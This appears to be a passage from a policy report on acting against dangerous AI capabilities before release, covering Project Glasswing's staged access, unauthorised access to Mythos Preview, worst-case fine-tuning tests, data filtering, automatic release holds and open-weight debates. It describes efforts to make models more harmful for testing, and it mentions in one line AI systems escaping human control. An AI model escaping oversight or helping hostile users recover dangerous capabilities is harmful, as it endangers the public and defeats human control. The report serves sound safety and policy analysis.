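Detection and response are linked in the same way. Suppose that half of all dangerous capabilities are easy to demonstrate, as with cyberattacks, and that evaluators detect 90% of these in time and 80% of the responses are appropriate. For the other half, such as help with biological weapons, suppose the figures are 50% and 20%. Average detection is still 70% and the average chance of an appropriate response is still 50%, but the policy now works 41% of the time instead of 35%, stopping 72% of the capabilities that are easy to demonstrate and 10% of the others.

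## Ways to act before the irreversible step

Some designs are meant to make an order more likely to stop a release, by having the developer wait longer or the evaluators finish sooner. Others are based on the assumption that the capability will spread anyway, and use the remaining time to prepare.

### Staged access and Project Glasswing

Staged access lengthens the warning lead time because the developer delays its own wider release. It also lets vetted defenders use the model before attackers have anything like it.

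The largest trial so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

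#### What the partners found and fixed

Finding flaws turned out to be easier than the rest of the work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as rated. Anthropic had reported roughly 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic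 to send reports more slowly.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck, a company that sells security data, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, 217 of them marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects, so it leaves out repairs that Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic has also said that it misses some fixes that maintainers make without a public notice. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic gave a higher figure at the end of November of 629 fixes among 5,087 flaws, which is still only about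 one in eight.

People have to check each finding before anyone can repair it. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months but had reviewed only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings straight to projects that sign up for it, so the maintainers do the checking. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six, all of them minor.

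Glasswing began 143 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks. That head start was useful for companies with their own security staff but far too short for volunteers. Business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

Organisations that joined later had even less time. On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The GLM-5.3 weights appeared 87 days after 2 June.

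Anthropic has since changed its disclosure rules. It used to give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, and waited another 45 days after a fix before publishing the full technical details. A flaw reported on the first day of Glasswing and fixed just before the deadline could therefore have stayed partly secret for about 135 of the 143 days. From January 2027, both periods will be 30 days for serious flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The shorter deadline will push software makers to fix flaws sooner, but it will expose the users of any that cannot meet it.

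#### Unauthorised access

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a private online forum, and one worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where the model was running from information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for attacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

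The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The case shows how hard it is to widen access safely. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Developers who stage access have to assume that an outsider will get in, which is a good reason to keep the weights on their own servers.

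#### Who chooses the users

All the launch partners were American. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe and found that only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model directly, The Decoder reported. In Britain, the few banks with access were mainly the local operations of American lenders, according to Reuters. Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, objected that "Europe cannot depend on private companies or decisions taken outside Europe", as quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The EU's cybersecurity agency was about to become the first EU body with access on 1 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). By then more than a third of the 143 days had passed.

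Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, by an adviser who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, warns that a badly designed Glasswing could become "a cartel that stifles innovation", with competitors begging its members for permission to release models. The essay proposes an independent body, with its own board and funding, that would cover every leading developer. If a company publicly promised to follow the body's code and then broke that promise, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the promise as deceptive without a new law from Congress.

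Somebody has to choose the first users, because giving everyone access to the model would also give attackers access. The choice matters because a British bank without access in April faced the same attackers in September as an American bank that had spent five months repairing its software. An independent body with published criteria could make the choice instead of Anthropic. It could rank applicants by how many people an attack on them would harm, and hear appeals from those it turned down.

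### Review before publication

Staged access works only while the weights stay private. If a developer intends to release the weights, the evaluation and the decision have to happen before publication.

#### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them run experiments without copying the weights.

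The middle tier is weak because it gives vetted researchers a copy of the model, which could leak. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. Only the sandbox keeps the release reversible. It may frustrate researchers who want to examine a model in depth, but a developer can give them deeper access inside the sandbox as trust grows. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

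#### Worst-case testing

Before publishing a model, a developer can train it for harm to learn how dangerous hostile users might make it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking competitions. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both areas. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

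This kind of test reveals before release what outsiders would otherwise discover afterward. It would have been valuable for GLM-5.2, since Z.ai's further training more than tripled the number of attack tasks the model could solve. But the test shows only what one team could achieve with the methods available at the time, and anyone with the weights can try again with newer methods. The comparison with existing open-weight models also allows risk to build up in small steps, which a fixed limit on the hostile version's capabilities would prevent.

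#### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so hostile users have little to recover. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

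The same experiments showed that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. The user then has to find the right documents, which is a real obstacle for a novice but a small one for an expert. The models tested were also tiny by current standards.

Filtering is much less promising against cyberattacks. The knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it, and GLM-5.3 learned to build attacks largely through practice tasks. Even in biology, removing dangerous material can make a model less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease, a drawback Bernardi and colleagues point out in related methods.

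Filtering training data fits poorly with monitor-then-act policies because the developer has to decide on it months before there is a model to test. Its advantage for these policies is that, if it works, nobody has to detect the danger in time.

### Powers prepared in advance

#### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's April 2026 plan, "radical optionality", would mostly shorten evaluation. It includes reporting rules, testing, legal protection for employees who reveal dangers, and a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on this because the stakes could be so large and the burden on companies is so small. For example, a reporting rule that the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

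Protecting employees who report dangers could save the most time, since staff often know about a capability long before outsiders can test it. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the authorities about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law.

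Critics may object that a government with more power to regulate will use it too readily. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that reporting rules and expert staff are hard to abuse. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, because a prepared government can act in a more targeted way if the public suddenly demands regulation.

Winter and Bullock deliberately left out broader emergency powers, which would allow fast action against a dangerous model. They fear that governments would use those powers against political enemies, and they cite the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic.

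That fear is reasonable, but it leaves the plan incomplete for open-weight models. The American and British institutes could already test Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they could not stop the release. Once weights are public, a capable government can still study the model, warn likely victims and prosecute people who misuse it, but it cannot get the weights back. Even a capable government can prevent publication only if someone has the authority to block it in time.

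#### Pre-authorised orders

Lawmakers could authorize intervention in advance. Winter and Bullock briefly mention conditional rules that take effect when a stated trigger occurs. Such a rule might forbid a developer to publish a model's weights for 60 days after a test shows that the model can attack well-defended systems. Officials would not need to make a new decision when the test result arrived.

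The table shows the chance that each kind of order works in time, based on the ranges and the 70% chance of detection from the earlier estimate.

| Kind of order | Response time | Release 14 days away | Release 28 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide case by case | 10–77 days | 4% | 19% |
| Automatic after an outside evaluator's finding | 7–63 days | 9% | 26% |
| Automatic after the developer's own finding | 5 hours to 15 days | 65% | 70% |

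Removing the officials' decision helps only a little, because outside evaluators still take up most of the time. Attaching the order to the developer's own tests helps much more. The figures are also somewhat pessimistic, since they allow up to 15 days for an order to take effect. An order against publishing a file can take effect immediately, because nobody depends on the file yet.

If the order depends on the developer's tests, the company has a strong reason not to find anything, the same pressure that Karnofsky described inside Anthropic. But for a release 28 days away, this design still does better than an order based on outside findings unless the chance of detection falls from 70% to below 26%. Audits and protections for employees would make such a fall less likely.

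A badly chosen trigger would be harder to fix. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, though they acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power and that the US Supreme Court has limited how much Congress can delegate. As a compromise, Congress could set the length of the hold and the kind of harm that justifies it, and an agency could choose the tests.

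An automatic hold will also stop some safe models. That is tolerable if the hold expires by itself and the government has to go to court to extend it.

### Preparing for the capability to spread

If a capability will reach everyone within months, defenders can use those months to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that this adaptation buffer is a more realistic basis for policy than trying to restrict dangerous models indefinitely.

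Toner starts from the falling cost of matching an existing model. A government can keep track of the few companies able to build the best model at any moment. But to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, it would have to watch ever smaller organisations and eventually individuals. Controls would become more intrusive as they became less effective.

Toner still supports short delays because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting people begin earlier. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI warned that its models were close to doing this.

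Bernardi and colleagues sort preparations by where they interrupt the harm. *Avoidance* makes misuse harder or riskier to attempt, *defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. Against AI-assisted attacks on a power grid, countries could agree to prosecute attackers across borders (avoidance), operators could share threat information (defence), and spare equipment could restore supply quickly (remedy). Many of these measures work whichever model the attacker uses, so they would also help against a model that evaluators had missed.

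#### Which harms fit into a buffer of months

The buffer for writing cyberattacks lasted less than five months. Nobody has measured one for biological weapons, so the last column shows what would be possible if that buffer were about as long.

| Danger | Main defence | Achievable in about five months? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in commercial software | The maker repairs them and users install the update | Largely, if the maker has enough staff |
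| Flaws in volunteer-run software | The same | Only the most urgent |
| Flaws in power, water and other critical systems | Repair or replacement; isolating the equipment; backup supplies | Isolation and some backups; replacement seldom |
| Known pathogens | Screening DNA orders; stocks of protective equipment | Partly, if suppliers and stocks are ready |
| New pathogens | Vaccines | No |

The last answer is based on the fastest case on record, Britain's approval of a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Most people waited longer for a dose. Preparation against biological threats therefore has to begin well before the first demonstration. The buffer is most useful where defenders already know what to do and can do it quickly, which is truer of well-staffed software companies than of hospitals or water utilities.

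Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. Z.ai's further training of GLM-5.2 was a mild version of the second case. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

#### Resilience or restriction

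In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further and argue that resilience should largely replace restrictions on what companies may release. They call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it addresses harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They also argue that restricting releases depends on a single point of control, which could fail after one advance that makes training cheaper.

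Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence is the history of computer security. Automatic tools surpassed unaided humans at finding software flaws years ago, and anyone could download them for free. Defenders made better use of them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the earlier transition to an internet full of viruses was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now.

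Glasswing supports Kapoor and Narayanan on the value of preparation but weakens the comparison with older tools. AI can now find flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them, so giving everyone the same tool may help attackers first. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that restricting access might help in the short run, and that early evaluations, done well, could give defenders more time. So they disagree with Toner mostly about how long restrictions should last and how broad they should be.

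Resilience also depends on governments that have struggled to act in time. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the neglect of resilience on the US federal government's difficulty in passing laws, allocating money and coordinating agencies. A temporary hold requires much less of a government than rebuilding the defences of thousands of hospitals, but without that rebuilding it only postpones the attacks. A 60-day hold is far more useful if the money and staff for the rebuilding are already in place.

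A statute that authorised short holds in advance would meet one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three objections, because legislators would have debated and voted on it. It would still burden developers because of crimes other people might commit.

### The case for publishing weights

#### Research and competition

Open weights let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because Z.ai had published the weights, and many experiments on safeguards need a model that researchers can alter. Publication also spreads power over AI beyond a few large companies. The size of the economic benefit is unclear because few researchers have measured it directly for advanced models. Özcan and colleagues infer it mostly from studies of open-source software.

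These benefits are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay. A researcher who studies how models store knowledge can usually learn as much from a six-month-old model. Small companies lose more from a delay, because their customers compare them with rivals that use the newest models.

#### Sovereignty and defence

A country that relies on hosted models depends on foreign companies and their governments. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the danger of this dependence. Nobody can cut off a hospital's access to an open-weight model that it runs on its own machines. Defenders can also adapt such a model to their own systems and avoid filters that wrongly flag security work as an attack.

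Published weights offer only partial independence. CEPS (2026) notes that open models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, so a European user controls the current version but not whether there will be another. Attackers also get the model on the same day as defenders such as hospitals. For the most dangerous models, it would be better to guarantee access for foreign defenders, perhaps with copies controlled by allied governments. That would mean more copies to guard, but far fewer than publication creates.

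#### Free speech

In the United States, a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument for source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the Constitution protects it because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court agreed that code is speech, but ruled that Congress could restrict what the program did.

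Weights look more like the second case, since people publish them mainly so that computers can run them, and nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. But researchers also study weights and build on them, and Vagle considered the question unsettled. American courts are also especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, and a policy for weights requires such orders.

The wording of a law therefore matters. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the first draft of a 1995 US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. A short hold on releasing model weights, based on a model's tested capabilities, would probably stand a better chance in court than an open-ended ban, and it should leave developers free to publish their research papers.

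#### Rivals who publish anyway

CEPS argues that one company's restraint lasts only until open models catch up. This is true, but few developers can be the first to publish an open model that catches up, and at least one, Z.ai, has shown it will wait a little. Each open model published also gives everyone else a better starting point for further training, so a delay by one company can slow others.

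A 1979 US case shows that a hold can delay publication even when others have the same information. In March, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter containing much of the same material, and the government dropped the case. The order had delayed the article for about six months, longer than open-weight developers took to match Mythos Preview at writing attacks.
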